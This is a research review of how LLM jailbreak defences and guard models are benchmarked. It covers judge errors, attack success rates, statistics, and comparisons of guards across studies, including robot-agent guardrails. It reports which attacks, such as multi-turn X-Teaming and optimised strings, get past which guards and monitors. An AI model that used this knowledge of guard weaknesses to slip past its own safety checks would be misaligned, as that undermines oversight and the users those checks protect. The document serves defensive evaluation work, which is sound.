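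These experiments compare attacks, so not all their findings apply to defences. Suppose two input filters protect the same target model, receive the same stored prompts and can only block. With fixed settings, the target gives the same response to any prompt that both filters allow, so any mistake the judge makes in scoring it affects both ASRs equally. The judge can bias the comparison only through prompts that one filter blocks and the other allows. This doesn't hold for defences that rewrite the prompt or alter the response, because they change the text that the judge scores.

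The effect of the attack budget carries over more directly. An adaptive attack that gets 25 attempts against one defence and five against another could produce a similar reversal. Experimenters can easily allow unequal numbers of attempts by accident if they limit the attack by time and one defence is slower.

### Guard models as judges

Many researchers use guard models as judges. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (*AnchorRep*, 2026) tested several while developing a model-based defence. Their 500 test responses included 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones with human labels. They treated the other 100, garbled outputs from attacks with optimised strings, as harmless. In the table, the smaller HarmBench judge has 7 billion parameters and the larger has 13 billion.

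| Judge | Harmful responses counted, of 200 | Ordinary harmless responses counted, of 200 | Garbled outputs counted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 111 | 5 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 137 | 5 | 71 |
| HarmBench, smaller | 137 | 22 | 13 |
| HarmBench, larger | 160 | 56 | 13 |

Llama Guard 3 missed almost half of the harmful responses. WildGuard missed fewer and did as well on ordinary harmless text, but it counted most of the garbled outputs as successful attacks. A defence that often makes a model produce nonsense would therefore look much less effective if WildGuard judged it than if Llama Guard 3 did.

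Wertheizer and colleagues give an example with Circuit Breakers, another model-based defence, on Llama 3. Their automated scoring, which combines simple text checks with WildGuard, gave an ASR of 2.9%, slightly higher than the undefended model's 2.5%. But 52 of the 58 responses it had counted as successful attacks were gibberish. After the researchers removed these and added some successes the scoring had missed, the ASR was about 0.5%. A similar check lowered the undefended model's ASR to about 1.5%, so Circuit Breakers, which had seemed slightly harmful, now appeared to help.

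The judge test has two weaknesses. Wertheizer and colleagues report that their complete scoring system made no mistakes on the 100 garbled outputs, but they had chosen those outputs with the same gibberish detector that the system uses, so it was almost certain to pass. The other judges' results on these outputs still stand, but they apply only to text that the detector found obviously garbled. The other 400 responses came from WildGuard's test set, which may favour WildGuard.

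Judges did worse in a larger test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the larger HarmBench judge, with human labels for 6,642 responses from five attacks on four open-weight models. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

That result applies to unusually difficult cases. To save labour, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had counted as harmful, which left out nearly all the clear refusals. A judge could do badly on this set and still be right about most responses in an ordinary test. The labels do show how unreliable a verdict of "harmful" can be. According to the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses (22%) as harmful, although its text gives 22% as the share rated harmless.

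One of the attacks sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that false positives inflate this attack's ASR especially strongly. The paper recommends collecting several positive responses for each request and multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for harmful responses that the judge missed.

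### When the judge is also the defence

If one guard model serves as both output classifier and judge, no response can meet the joint condition for a successful attack that Wang and colleagues give in *SoK*, their 2025 survey. Let $J(R) = 1$ mean that the shared model calls response $R$ harmful. It allows the response only if $J(R) = 0$, and counts a success only if $J(R) = 1$:

$$\text{success} = [J(R) = 0] \wedge [J(R) = 1] = \text{false for every } R$$

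When the same model, with the same settings, is both output classifier and judge, the ASR is zero by construction, because the classifier blocks every response the judge would count as harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 44.5% of the harmful responses in the AnchorRep test. If 60 of 100 attacks got a harmful response from the target model, a classifier with that miss rate would let about 27 of those responses reach the user, but the reported ASR would still be 0% with the same model as judge. Pratap and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as the judge in their audit, so adding it as an output classifier with the same settings would have produced an ASR of 0%.

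A milder version of the problem can occur when the classifier and the judge are different models with similar training. In the example above, a judge that catches 80% of harmful responses would find about 21 of the 27 if its mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. If the two models tended to miss the same responses, the judge would find fewer, and the defence would look better than it is.

Using the same model in the attack and as the final judge tends instead to make the ASR too high. Two of the attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested used Qwen3-30B to write prompts or judge attempts during the search, and the same model scored the final results. Such a search may find responses that Qwen3 wrongly counts as harmful.

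### Blocked attacks that would have failed anyway

Blocking an attack lowers the true ASR only if the attack would otherwise have succeeded. Let $H$ mean that an attack succeeds without the defence, and $B$ that the defence blocks it. For a defence that only blocks:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr(H) \times (1 - \Pr(B \mid H))$$

The ASR with no defence is $\Pr(H)$. For example, if 20 of 100 attacks would succeed without a filter, $\Pr(H)$ is 0.2. $\Pr(B \mid H)$ is the share of these otherwise successful attacks that the defence blocks. The bypass rate, $1 - \Pr(B)$, is calculated over all attacks, including those the target model would have refused, so it can rank defences differently from the ASR.

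| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of the 20 that would have succeeded | 5 | 15 |
| Blocked, of the 80 that would have failed | 55 | 5 |
| Bypass rate | 40% | 80% |
| ASR | 15% | 5% |

Filter A blocks three times as many attacks as filter B, but it also lets three times as many succeed. In the 2025 survey, Llama Guard's results as an input filter resembled filter A's. It blocked about 30% of all attacks, but only about 4% of those that would have succeeded. One plausible reason is that a guard and a well-trained target detect the same obvious requests, while a disguise that gets past the target often gets past the guard too.

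The same distinction applies to robots and other agents that act in an environment. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports both a bypass rate and a hazard success rate, the share of unsafe episodes in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The hazard success rate is typically lower, because an agent may fail to carry out an instruction that the guard allowed. A low hazard success rate could therefore result from an effective guard or from an agent that often fails to carry out instructions.

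The bypass rate may be more useful to someone who wants to put a filter around a different target model, since the original target's refusals won't come with the filter. The ASR is more useful for judging the complete system the experimenters tested.

Blocking can also lower the measured ASR without preventing any harm. If attacks truly succeed on 4% of requests, the earlier judge, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, gives a measured ASR of 8.4%. Suppose a filter then blocks half of all attacks, but none of the blocked attacks would have succeeded. The true rate is still 4%, but the judge scores the canned refusals as harmless, so the blocked half no longer produces false positives. The measured ASR falls to 5.9%, and the filter appears to have stopped almost a third of successful attacks.

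### Sampling error and paired results

Even if the judge makes no errors, a measured attack success rate is uncertain because a benchmark tests a limited number of requests. Suppose attacks succeed on 13 of 100 requests with one defence and on 10 of 100 with another. The 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with each result, are about 8% to 21% and 6% to 17%. If the two defences were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about half the time.

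These intervals are calculated as if each defence had been tested on a separate set of requests. When both are tested on the same 100, a paired test is usually more precise, because some requests are easy to jailbreak under either defence, and pairing removes this shared variation. The standard paired test here, McNemar's test, uses only the requests on which one defence failed and the other didn't. If the defences were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed.

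In the example, the p-value is 0.25 if the better defence's 10 failures are all among the other's 13, and 0.68 if the two sets of failures don't overlap. Neither result is good evidence of a difference. The defences would have to differ on at least six requests, all in favour of the same defence, for the p-value to fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of requests needed. If the true rates are 13% and 10%, an unpaired test needs about 1,800 requests per defence for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A paired test needs about 260 if every attack that succeeds against the better defence also succeeds against the worse one. In practice the overlap is partial, so the number lies between these two. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping the request-level records that a paired test needs.

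Sending each request many times does not replace using more requests. Nguyen and colleagues collected 5,000 responses, 100 to each of 50 requests, but those 50 requests may not represent harmful requests in general. Attacks that involve random choices also need several complete runs, because another run may find different prompts.

A larger sample doesn't correct the judge's mistakes either. With the hypothetical judge described earlier, a defence with a true rate of 2% would have a measured ASR close to 6.7% however many requests the experimenters used, and adding requests would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong figure.

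## What the shared benchmarks found

The 2025 survey *SoK* tests prompt filters and guard models with the same attacks, target models and judge. It covers nine defences in 13 configurations, because the researchers ran three guard models at both the input and the output and used two versions of SelfDefend. Five of the survey's six authors also worked on SelfDefend, but it did not come first on either target model.

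### Average results on two target models

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for nine of the 13 configurations. The averages over all nine attacks come from the paper, except the one for Vicuna without a defence. The paper gives 64.9% for that row, but the nine results average 62.3%, so the table uses 62.3%. The single-turn averages, which leave out the two multi-turn attacks, were calculated for this report from the paper's published results, as were all later averages that omit an attack.

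| Defence | Llama-3, all nine attacks | Llama-3, seven single-turn | Vicuna, all nine attacks | Vicuna, seven single-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 14.2 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 13.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.5 |
| GuardReasoner on responses | 14.1 | 3.1 | 19.2 | 10.4 |
| WildGuard on prompts | 14.3 | 2.5 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8 | 8.2 | 41.1 | 36.9 |
| SelfDefend, intention-based | 15.0 | 3.6 | 19.9 | 9.6 |
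| Prompt Guard | 16.3 | 4.8 | 34.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 22.7 | 13.1 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9 | 13.7 | 57.0 | 55.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3 | 14.1 | 53.7 | 42.5 |

On Llama-3, GuardReasoner had the lowest average when it checked prompts, and SmoothLLM had the highest. The five best configurations are within 1.5 points of each other, a gap that could plausibly be due to chance, since six of the nine attacks used only 100 requests. Llama-3 also left little room for defences to improve results, because six of the attacks succeeded on 13% of requests or fewer without a defence.

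The differences are larger on Vicuna, which is much easier to jailbreak. The 13 configurations rank similarly on the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order). Gradient Cuff (fourth to eighth) and GradSafe (ninth to last) dropped furthest on Vicuna. Both use the target model's internals, and *SoK* suggests that they depend on the target's own safety training, which is weak in Vicuna. GradSafe's average of 63.9% is below the misprinted figure for no defence but slightly above the corrected one. It let through 99.5% of attacks on Vicuna.

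The poor result for Llama Guard applies to the first version, from 2023, which Meta built on Llama 2, so it is weak evidence about versions 3 and 4.

### How one attack can change the ranking

X-Teaming is a multi-turn attack in which a language model plans a conversation and revises its messages as it goes. It succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama-3 even when GuardReasoner checked the prompts. This result accounts for about three quarters of the 13.5% average attack success rate under GuardReasoner.

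X-Teaming also explains why Gradient Cuff appears to do almost as well on Llama-3 as WildGuard applied to prompts. WildGuard leads by only 0.5 points over all nine attacks, but by 4.5 points when X-Teaming is excluded, with average attack success rates of 4.1% for WildGuard and 8.6% for Gradient Cuff. X-Teaming succeeded on 96% of requests against WildGuard and 64% against Gradient Cuff, which almost cancels out WildGuard's advantage on the other attacks. Gradient Cuff was less effective against X-Teaming on Vicuna, where the attack succeeded on 93% of requests.

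SmoothLLM's last place on Llama-3 depends on the other multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, which uses a fixed set of 600 prompts. ActorAttack's ASR was 22.7% without a defence and 89.3% with SmoothLLM. Without this attack, SmoothLLM's average ASR is 23.0%, slightly better than the 23.8% for no defence.

The random typing errors that SmoothLLM adds are unlikely to make an attack almost four times as successful. Its figures for ActorAttack also look odd because the ASR equals the bypass rate on both target models, at 89.3% on Llama-3 and 87.7% on Vicuna. If both figures were correct, every ActorAttack attempt that SmoothLLM let through would have produced a response with the judge's highest harm score. Prompt Guard let through 99.5% of the same attempts on Llama-3, but its ASR was only 22.5%.

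The most likely explanation is that someone recorded the bypass rate in place of the ASR. The paper does not mention the match. Another SmoothLLM result also suggests a recording or scoring error. For X-Teaming on Vicuna, the ASR is 98% and the bypass rate is 97%, but under the paper's definitions the ASR cannot exceed the bypass rate, because an attack has to get past the defence to count as successful.

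If ActorAttack's true ASR were the same with SmoothLLM as with no defence, SmoothLLM's average ASR on Llama-3 would be 22.9%, close to Llama Guard's. But SmoothLLM may still have made Llama-3 less safe against some prompts. The ASR for hand-written jailbreaks rose from 7.8% to 11.5%, an increase that chance would rarely produce with 1,000 prompts. On Vicuna, the ASR for the same prompts fell from 47.4% to 40.2%. These results fit the suggestion by Pratap and colleagues that random characters can disturb wording that a well-trained model has learned to refuse.

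### Variation between runs

Three of the nine attacks generate new prompts for each defended system, so their results can differ from run to run even if the defence does nothing. The variation can be large. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter let through every prompt from an attack whose prompts are written by a model, so the ASR should have stayed close to the undefended 53%, but it rose to 83%.

A 30-point change in the result for one attack moves a nine-attack average by 3.3 points, which is more than the 2.9-point gap between GuardReasoner and WildGuard on prompts when they protect Vicuna. The results are steadier on Llama-3. In five cases, a defence let through every prompt from one of these three attacks, and the ASR stayed within five points of the undefended figure.

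The filter's results also depend on which model the attacker optimised the prompts for. It blocked 96% of the optimised strings made for Vicuna but only 38% of those made for Llama-3, with the threshold set the same way. The strings that work on Llama-3 were apparently less garbled. A bypass rate measured on prompts for one target may therefore not apply to another, even though the filter does not use the target model.

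### Blocked prompts and prevented harm

One test used 315 harmful requests in Bengali from the MultiJail collection. WildGuard, used as an input filter, blocked 64 of them (20%). The attack success rate on Llama-3 was 4.4% with or without the filter, so Llama-3 would apparently have refused all 64 anyway or given answers that the judge did not count as harmful.

WildGuard blocked the same share of these prompts when it protected Vicuna, and the attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.7%. About 21 of the 64 blocked prompts would have succeeded on Vicuna without WildGuard.

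A guard can also be better at blocking the attacks that would otherwise succeed. On Llama-3, GuardReasoner blocked 26% of all ActorAttack attempts at the input, but it seems to have blocked 37% of those that would have succeeded, since the ASR fell from 22.7% to 14.3%. This assumes that the target model gives the same responses in both tests.

### Checks at the input and the output

For all three guard models that checked responses, the ASR equals the bypass rate for every attack on both target models, because the paper's bypass rate for output classifiers counts only harmful responses that get through.

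*SoK* nevertheless compares bypass rates at the input and the output. It says that GuardReasoner has the best bypass rate at the output, 14.1% on Llama-3 compared with 28.0% at the input, and suggests that the output version doesn't also have the best ASR because of overlap with the target's own refusals. But the 14.1% is already the ASR. The ASR at the input is 13.5%, which is too close to show that either position is better.

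The gap is larger on Vicuna. WildGuard's average ASR was 18.5% when it checked prompts and 22.5% when it checked responses, and GuardReasoner's was 15.6% and 19.2%. Most of this difference comes from an attack that repeatedly alters hand-written templates and can query the target up to 200 times. The attack succeeded on 1% of requests when WildGuard checked prompts and 41% when WildGuard checked responses. For GuardReasoner, the figures were 4% and 48%.

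Without that attack, both guards do slightly better checking responses than checking prompts: 20.2% compared with 20.6% for WildGuard, and 15.6% compared with 17.0% for GuardReasoner. The template prompts may be easy to recognise at the input because they keep the general form of well-known jailbreaks. Checking responses works better on disguised requests. An attack that split the request into less suspicious parts had an ASR of 33% when WildGuard checked prompts and 9% when it checked responses.

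These results are a reason to use both checks, but *SoK*'s published tables do not include a configuration that combines them. The ASR of the combination would depend on whether the two checks miss the same attacks.

Guards that are language models have another possible weakness, because they have to read text that an attacker wrote. They were tested on 203 prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the ones a model already has. None of the injections made a guard abandon its safety check and produce an unrelated answer, but the guards were only moderately good at flagging them as attacks.

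### Multi-turn attacks

The two multi-turn attacks gave very different results. Against the fixed ActorAttack prompts, the best defence was GuardReasoner checking responses, which cut the ASR from 22.7% to 10.7% on Llama-3 and from 23.8% to 10.0% on Vicuna. WildGuard, also checking responses, lowered it to 14.8% and 16.5%. The first Llama Guard made almost no difference, at 22.3% and 23.0%.

No defence worked well against X-Teaming. On Llama-3, its ASR was 91% without a defence and between 91% and 97% with 11 of the 13 configurations. The exceptions were SmoothLLM, at 85%, and Gradient Cuff, at 64%. On Vicuna, every configuration had an ASR of at least 90%. Nearly all of these results are too close to 100% to show which guard is better.

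X-Teaming is a harder test partly because it can respond to the defended system. If a guard blocks one message, the attacking model can try different wording. The paper names that model, but its list of attack settings gives no limit on the number of attempts. The high ASRs could therefore reflect a large number of attempts as well as weak guards.

*SoK* concludes that "session-level" guards are vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. It puts the three output classifiers in this group because they read the prompt together with the response. They don't follow the whole conversation, so the test is weak evidence about defences designed to do so. The audit by Pratap and colleagues did test a conversation monitor, which raised no alarm in 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. These two quite different approaches both did badly, but neither test included a guard model trained specifically to classify long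 conversations.

### PandaBench and the effect of the judge

*SoK*'s results come from only two target models. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested many more with PandaGuard, a program for combining attacks, defences, target models and judges. It includes 19 attacks and 12 defences. Its benchmark, PandaBench, covers 49 language models and uses the 100 base requests from JailbreakBench. The description of the benchmark's experiments lists nine defences, not 12.

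Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B wherever an attack or a defence needed a second language model, so no defence could do better simply because its second model was stronger. The results may not apply to the same defences with a better second model.

Every defence lowered the average attack success rate (ASR), and for most target models the reduction was between a third and a half. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had little room to improve, with ASRs below 3% without a defence, while DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 model had undefended ASRs above 20%. Requests about malware, fraud and privacy remained harder to defend against than those in other categories.

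The two defences that reword the prompt, paraphrasing and semantic smoothing, were among the most effective. So was SelfDefense, which has a model check its own answer and is a different method from SelfDefend. The perplexity filter gave weak protection. None of PandaBench's 12 defences is a trained guard model such as WildGuard or GuardReasoner, so its results can't be used to check the top of *SoK*'s ranking.

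The researchers scored the same responses with four judges: a rule that looks for refusal phrases at the start of a response, and three language models. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B all had the same instructions, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The rule gave a higher ASR than the language models for every defence. Shen and colleagues measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa:

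$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one reports a success. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa between the rule and the language models was only 0.071 to 0.126. The language models agreed moderately with one another.

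Two judges can rank the defences the same way even when their kappa is low. Suppose the rule counts 60% of responses as successes and a language model counts 8%, all of them among the rule's 60%. The judges agree on 48% of responses and would agree on 41.6% by chance, so kappa is 0.11. If the rule's extra successes were spread evenly across the defences, both judges could still produce the same ranking.

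The ranking changes if the extra successes one judge counts are mainly against certain defences. This could happen with defences that reword prompts. If the rewording makes a harmful request harmless, the target model answers it normally, without a refusal phrase. The rule counts that answer as a successful jailbreak, while a language model that compares it with the original request should not. The language-model judges also gave different results for some defences. Shen and colleagues describe these differences only in general terms and show the results in charts, so the text does not show how many places any defence moves.

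### Guards for robots and other embodied agents

In robotics, the judge can check what happened as well as what the model wrote. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, from October 2026, has the same first author as *SoK*. It tests six guards in a simulated home, where a language model plans actions for a robot. The researchers applied five attacks to 300 unsafe instructions, such as starting a fire, and also tested 300 safe ones.

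The table shows the bypass rate (how often the guard never intervened) and the hazard success rate (how often the harm occurred in the simulator), both as percentages averaged over the attacks. Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard are trained guard models, shown here in the version that reads only the instruction.

| Guard | Bypass, GPT-4o as planner | Hazard, GPT-4o | Bypass, DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner | Hazard, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
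|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7 | – | 41.9 |
| RoboSafe | 7.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
| MADRA | 22.1 | 13.4 | 47.9 | 24.6 |
| EMBGuard | 33.1 | 19.7 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 17.7 |
| AgentSpec | 80.5 | 35.6 | 79.9 | 31.6 |
| RoboGuard | 82.1 | 23.9 | 92.7 | 23.7 |

RoboSafe, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out, has the lowest rates in every column. But with GPT-4o as the planner, it stopped 92.8% of attacks and 91.0% of safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them. Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at telling them apart, stopping 60.0% of attacks and only 2.7% of safe instructions.

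RoboGuard has the highest bypass rate but prevents more harm than AgentSpec. The paper attributes this to RoboGuard's ability to send an unsafe plan back for revision, but that doesn't fit the definition of the bypass rate. With DeepSeek as the planner, RoboGuard supposedly intervened in only 7.3% of attacks, yet the hazard success rate fell by 18.2 points. A guard can't prevent harm in more cases than it intervenes in. The paper probably counts an attack as a bypass if RoboGuard requested a revision and then allowed the new plan. If so, the hazard success rate is the better measure of what RoboGuard does.

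MADRA, in which several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe, did much better with GPT-4o as the planner than with DeepSeek. The paper attributes this to attacks that adapt to the planner. That could explain part of the change, but MADRA also did worse with DeepSeek on attacks that use fixed templates. On one of these, its bypass rate rose from 29.7% with GPT-4o to 61.3% with DeepSeek. Llama Guard 3 Vision's rate barely changed (37.8% and 38.3%), so the instructions were probably much the same in both tests. The cause may be in MADRA itself, for example if its debating agents used a different language model each time.

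Giving the trained guards a camera image made both of them miss more attacks, with either planner and whether they checked the instruction or the finished plan. With GPT-4o as the planner, EMBGuard's bypass rate on instructions rose from 33.1% to 64.1%. The researchers suggest that an ordinary household scene distracts from the harmful instruction. The guards also flagged fewer safe tasks when they had the image, so they may have missed more attacks partly because they became less likely to flag anything.

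### Agreement between studies

Two further studies tested some of the defences in *SoK* under different conditions. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran eight defences against 16 attacks and averaged the results over up to eight target models. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised the study's 160 requests for including some that break no rule, which makes the attack success rates hard to interpret.

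The study compares three versions of Llama Guard. Against an attack that alters hand-written templates, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55% without a defence, 39% with version 1, 30% with version 2 and 18% with version 3. Against a model-written attack, it was 61% without a defence and 44%, 35% and 32% with versions 1, 2 and 3. Version 2 did worse than version 1 on one set of hand-written prompts, where the ASR was 13% with version 1, 20% with version 2 and 6% with version 3. These results support the view that *SoK* would have given Llama Guard a better score if it had tested a newer version.

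The same guard can also appear much more effective in one study than in another. In *SoK*, a closely related template attack had an ASR of 82% on undefended Vicuna and 81% when the first Llama Guard checked prompts. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the same version of Llama Guard cut the ASR by more than a quarter. One possible reason is that the attack in *SoK* generated new prompts against the guarded system and could search for ones that Llama Guard missed.

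Perplexity filters did badly overall in both studies and in PandaBench, though they often stopped optimised strings. The results for translated requests were less consistent. The filter Chu and colleagues used blocked 86% of requests in Zulu, while the one in *SoK* blocked none in Bengali. The languages, reference models and thresholds may all have contributed to this gap.

*AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 defences on Vicuna-7B, with 50 HarmBench requests and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. One of its attacks, also used in *SoK*, produces readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters prompts and keeps the most effective ones. The table shows this attack's ASR, in per cent, in the two studies. *SoK* used a larger Vicuna model and a different judge.

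| Study | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | 66 | 66 | 52 | 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 92 | 90 | 74 | 0 |

The three defences ranked in the same order in both studies, despite differences in model size, requests and judge. SmoothLLM cut the ASR by about a fifth in each, although the undefended ASRs were 26 points apart. Prompt Guard was best both times, but it stopped the attack completely in only one study. This is limited evidence that rankings are stable in general, because the comparison covers only one type of attack and three defences.

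The rank of prompt rewording varied between benchmarks. It was among the best defences in PandaBench, and in the tests by Zhang and colleagues paraphrasing cut the ASR of the genetic attack from 92% to 46%. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, however, semantic smoothing, which also rewords prompts, had the highest average ASR of the five single-turn defences. The audit used only fluent prompts, whose harmful meaning survives a faithful rewrite, while PandaBench included optimised strings and other attacks that depend more on exact wording. The rewriting model may matter too, since a safety-trained model might refuse to paraphrase a harmful request or leave out the harmful part, and so act partly as a guard.

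Prompt Guard is the clearest example of how a benchmark's choice of attacks can reverse a ranking. Chu and colleagues found that it stopped nearly all attacks built from well-known jailbreak prompts, but only reduced ASR from 62% to 55% for requests split into parts and from 64% to 59% for one model-written attack. *SoK* found the same pattern on Vicuna. On hand-written prompts, optimised strings and altered templates, Prompt Guard's average ASR was 1.3%, compared with 11.6% for SelfDefend's intention-based version. On model-written prompts and requests split into parts, it was 67.0%, compared with 7.5% for SelfDefend.

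## False alarms, delay and memory

A defence that blocks every prompt has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but makes the system useless. A filter that blocks half of all prompts at random would halve the ASR, at least for attackers with one attempt per request, without detecting any attacks. A useful filter blocks a much larger share of attacks than of legitimate prompts, so defences should be compared on their false-positive rate (FPR) as well as their ASR.

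### Matching the false-positive rate

Operators can make most guards stricter by lowering the threshold. If guard A has a lower ASR than guard B but a higher FPR, guard B might do just as well at a lower threshold. A fair comparison therefore sets both thresholds to give the same FPR. The tester runs each guard on a calibration set $C$ of harmless prompts and picks the threshold that only a share $\alpha$ of the scores exceed:

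$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the guard's score for prompt $x$, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the value below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the score that only ten of them exceed.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used this method on detectors that read a target model's internal activations. The table shows results for two of them on Llama-3, with true-positive rates averaged over 12 kinds of attack. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples, while the linear probe applies a simple trained formula to the prompt's activations.

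| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate at 1% FPR | True-positive rate at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe catches more than twice as many attacks as MTK, but at 5% MTK leads by six points. MTK's lead is less certain than the probe's because another random seed might have done worse. The seed helps decide which stored examples MTK uses, and the one its developers used gave the best average AUROC of 50 runs on Llama-3.

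AUROC summarises the ROC curve across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. MTK has the higher AUROC, but much of the curve covers FPRs that no operator would accept. It is more useful to plot the curve and compare the guards at FPRs that a real system could run at.

Small differences in FPR can go with large differences in the share of attacks caught. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks that combine a template with an optimised string when its FPR was 5.4%, and all of them when its FPR was 7.6%. Default thresholds are also a poor basis for comparison. According to *PromptShield* (2025), Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of prompt injections at its default threshold, with an FPR of about 3%, but only 12.8% when the researchers held the FPR to 1%.

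*SoK* reports each guard at a single threshold, so its results can't show how the guards would rank at equal FPRs. A defence with both a lower ASR and a lower FPR than another is still better at those settings.

### Two sets of harmless prompts

The FPR also depends on which harmless prompts the testers use. *SoK* uses two sets. The first is AlpacaEval, which has 805 ordinary instructions collected to test how well models follow instructions. A guard that blocks many of these would annoy most users. The second is a random 1,000 of the about 80,000 prompts in OR-Bench, which look harmful but aren't. A typical one asks for legitimate ways to keep one's assets from being discovered.

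To build the second set, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had a language model with few safety restrictions write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories. The same model rewrote each request as five prompts that were meant to be harmless but still trigger refusals. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe.

In a check against expert labels, the vote passed 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of harmless ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% would be harmful after it, and they estimate that the true starting share was below 10%. A perfect guard could therefore block up to about 18 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and appear to have an FPR of 1.8%.

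OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of these with no external defence. Results on this subset are not comparable with results on the full set. A guard's FPR excludes the target model's own refusals, so users may see many more refusals than the FPR suggests.

Neither set is a sample of real traffic, so both can understate the FPR. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% FPR on curated instructions, its FPR on prompts from real chatbot users was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the target model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR close to 5% but lowered detection. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe's average true-positive rate fell from 88.0% to 68.3%. *SALLIE* (2026) reports that one version of a detector had an FPR of 6% on test text after its developers had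 limited it to 0.1% on validation data.

Cunningham and colleagues evaluated two setups, one with separate input and output classifiers and one with an exchange classifier. Before comparing how well they resisted attacks, they set the thresholds so that both setups had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

### How many harmless prompts the guards blocked

In *SoK*, the version of SelfDefend that asks its detector to quote harmful text blocked 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts, the highest rate of any defence. *SoK* reports the other OR-Bench rates as scores scaled between the worst and best defences, and these imply that the intention-based version blocked at least 8.6%. The intention-based version blocked fewer of the prompts than the quoting version and had a lower average attack success rate on both target models.

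Gradient Cuff had the highest FPR on AlpacaEval, at 8.3%, or about 67 of the 805 prompts. This is arguably more serious than a similar rate on OR-Bench, because AlpacaEval's prompts are the kinds of request most people make.

Guards blocked far fewer harmless prompts when they checked responses instead of prompts. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of OR-Bench prompts at the input and less than 5% at the output. Suspicious questions often get plainly harmless answers, which a guard can check only at the output. On Llama-3, WildGuard's average ASR was only 1.5 points higher at the output, so most operators would probably prefer to check there if they could accept the delay.

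*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran three guards on encrypted prompts that the server could not read. Encryption changed only 0.3% of the guards' decisions. The test used AlpacaEval, 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and six kinds of attack, with Llama-3-8B as the target. JBShield, which looks for patterns of harmful and jailbreak prompts in the target's activations, was not in *SoK*'s comparison.

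| Guard | AlpacaEval prompts blocked, of 805 | OR-Bench prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Combined FPR | Average bypass rate | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11 | 22 | 1.83% | 38.7% | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | 1 | 2 | 0.17% | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| JBShield | 1 | 0 | 0.06% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

Llama Guard blocked 33 of the 1,805 harmless prompts, GradSafe three and JBShield one. But JBShield didn't lower the ASR of any of the six attacks, because the attack prompts it blocked, 23% on average, would all have failed anyway. GradSafe also prevented very few successful attacks. Min and colleagues therefore attribute the low FPRs of these two guards to their more permissive detection rules.

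Some of Llama Guard's 22 OR-Bench blocks may have been correct, since up to about 18 of the prompts could really be harmful. GradSafe raised three false alarms and JBShield raised one, a difference far too small to show that JBShield has a lower FPR.

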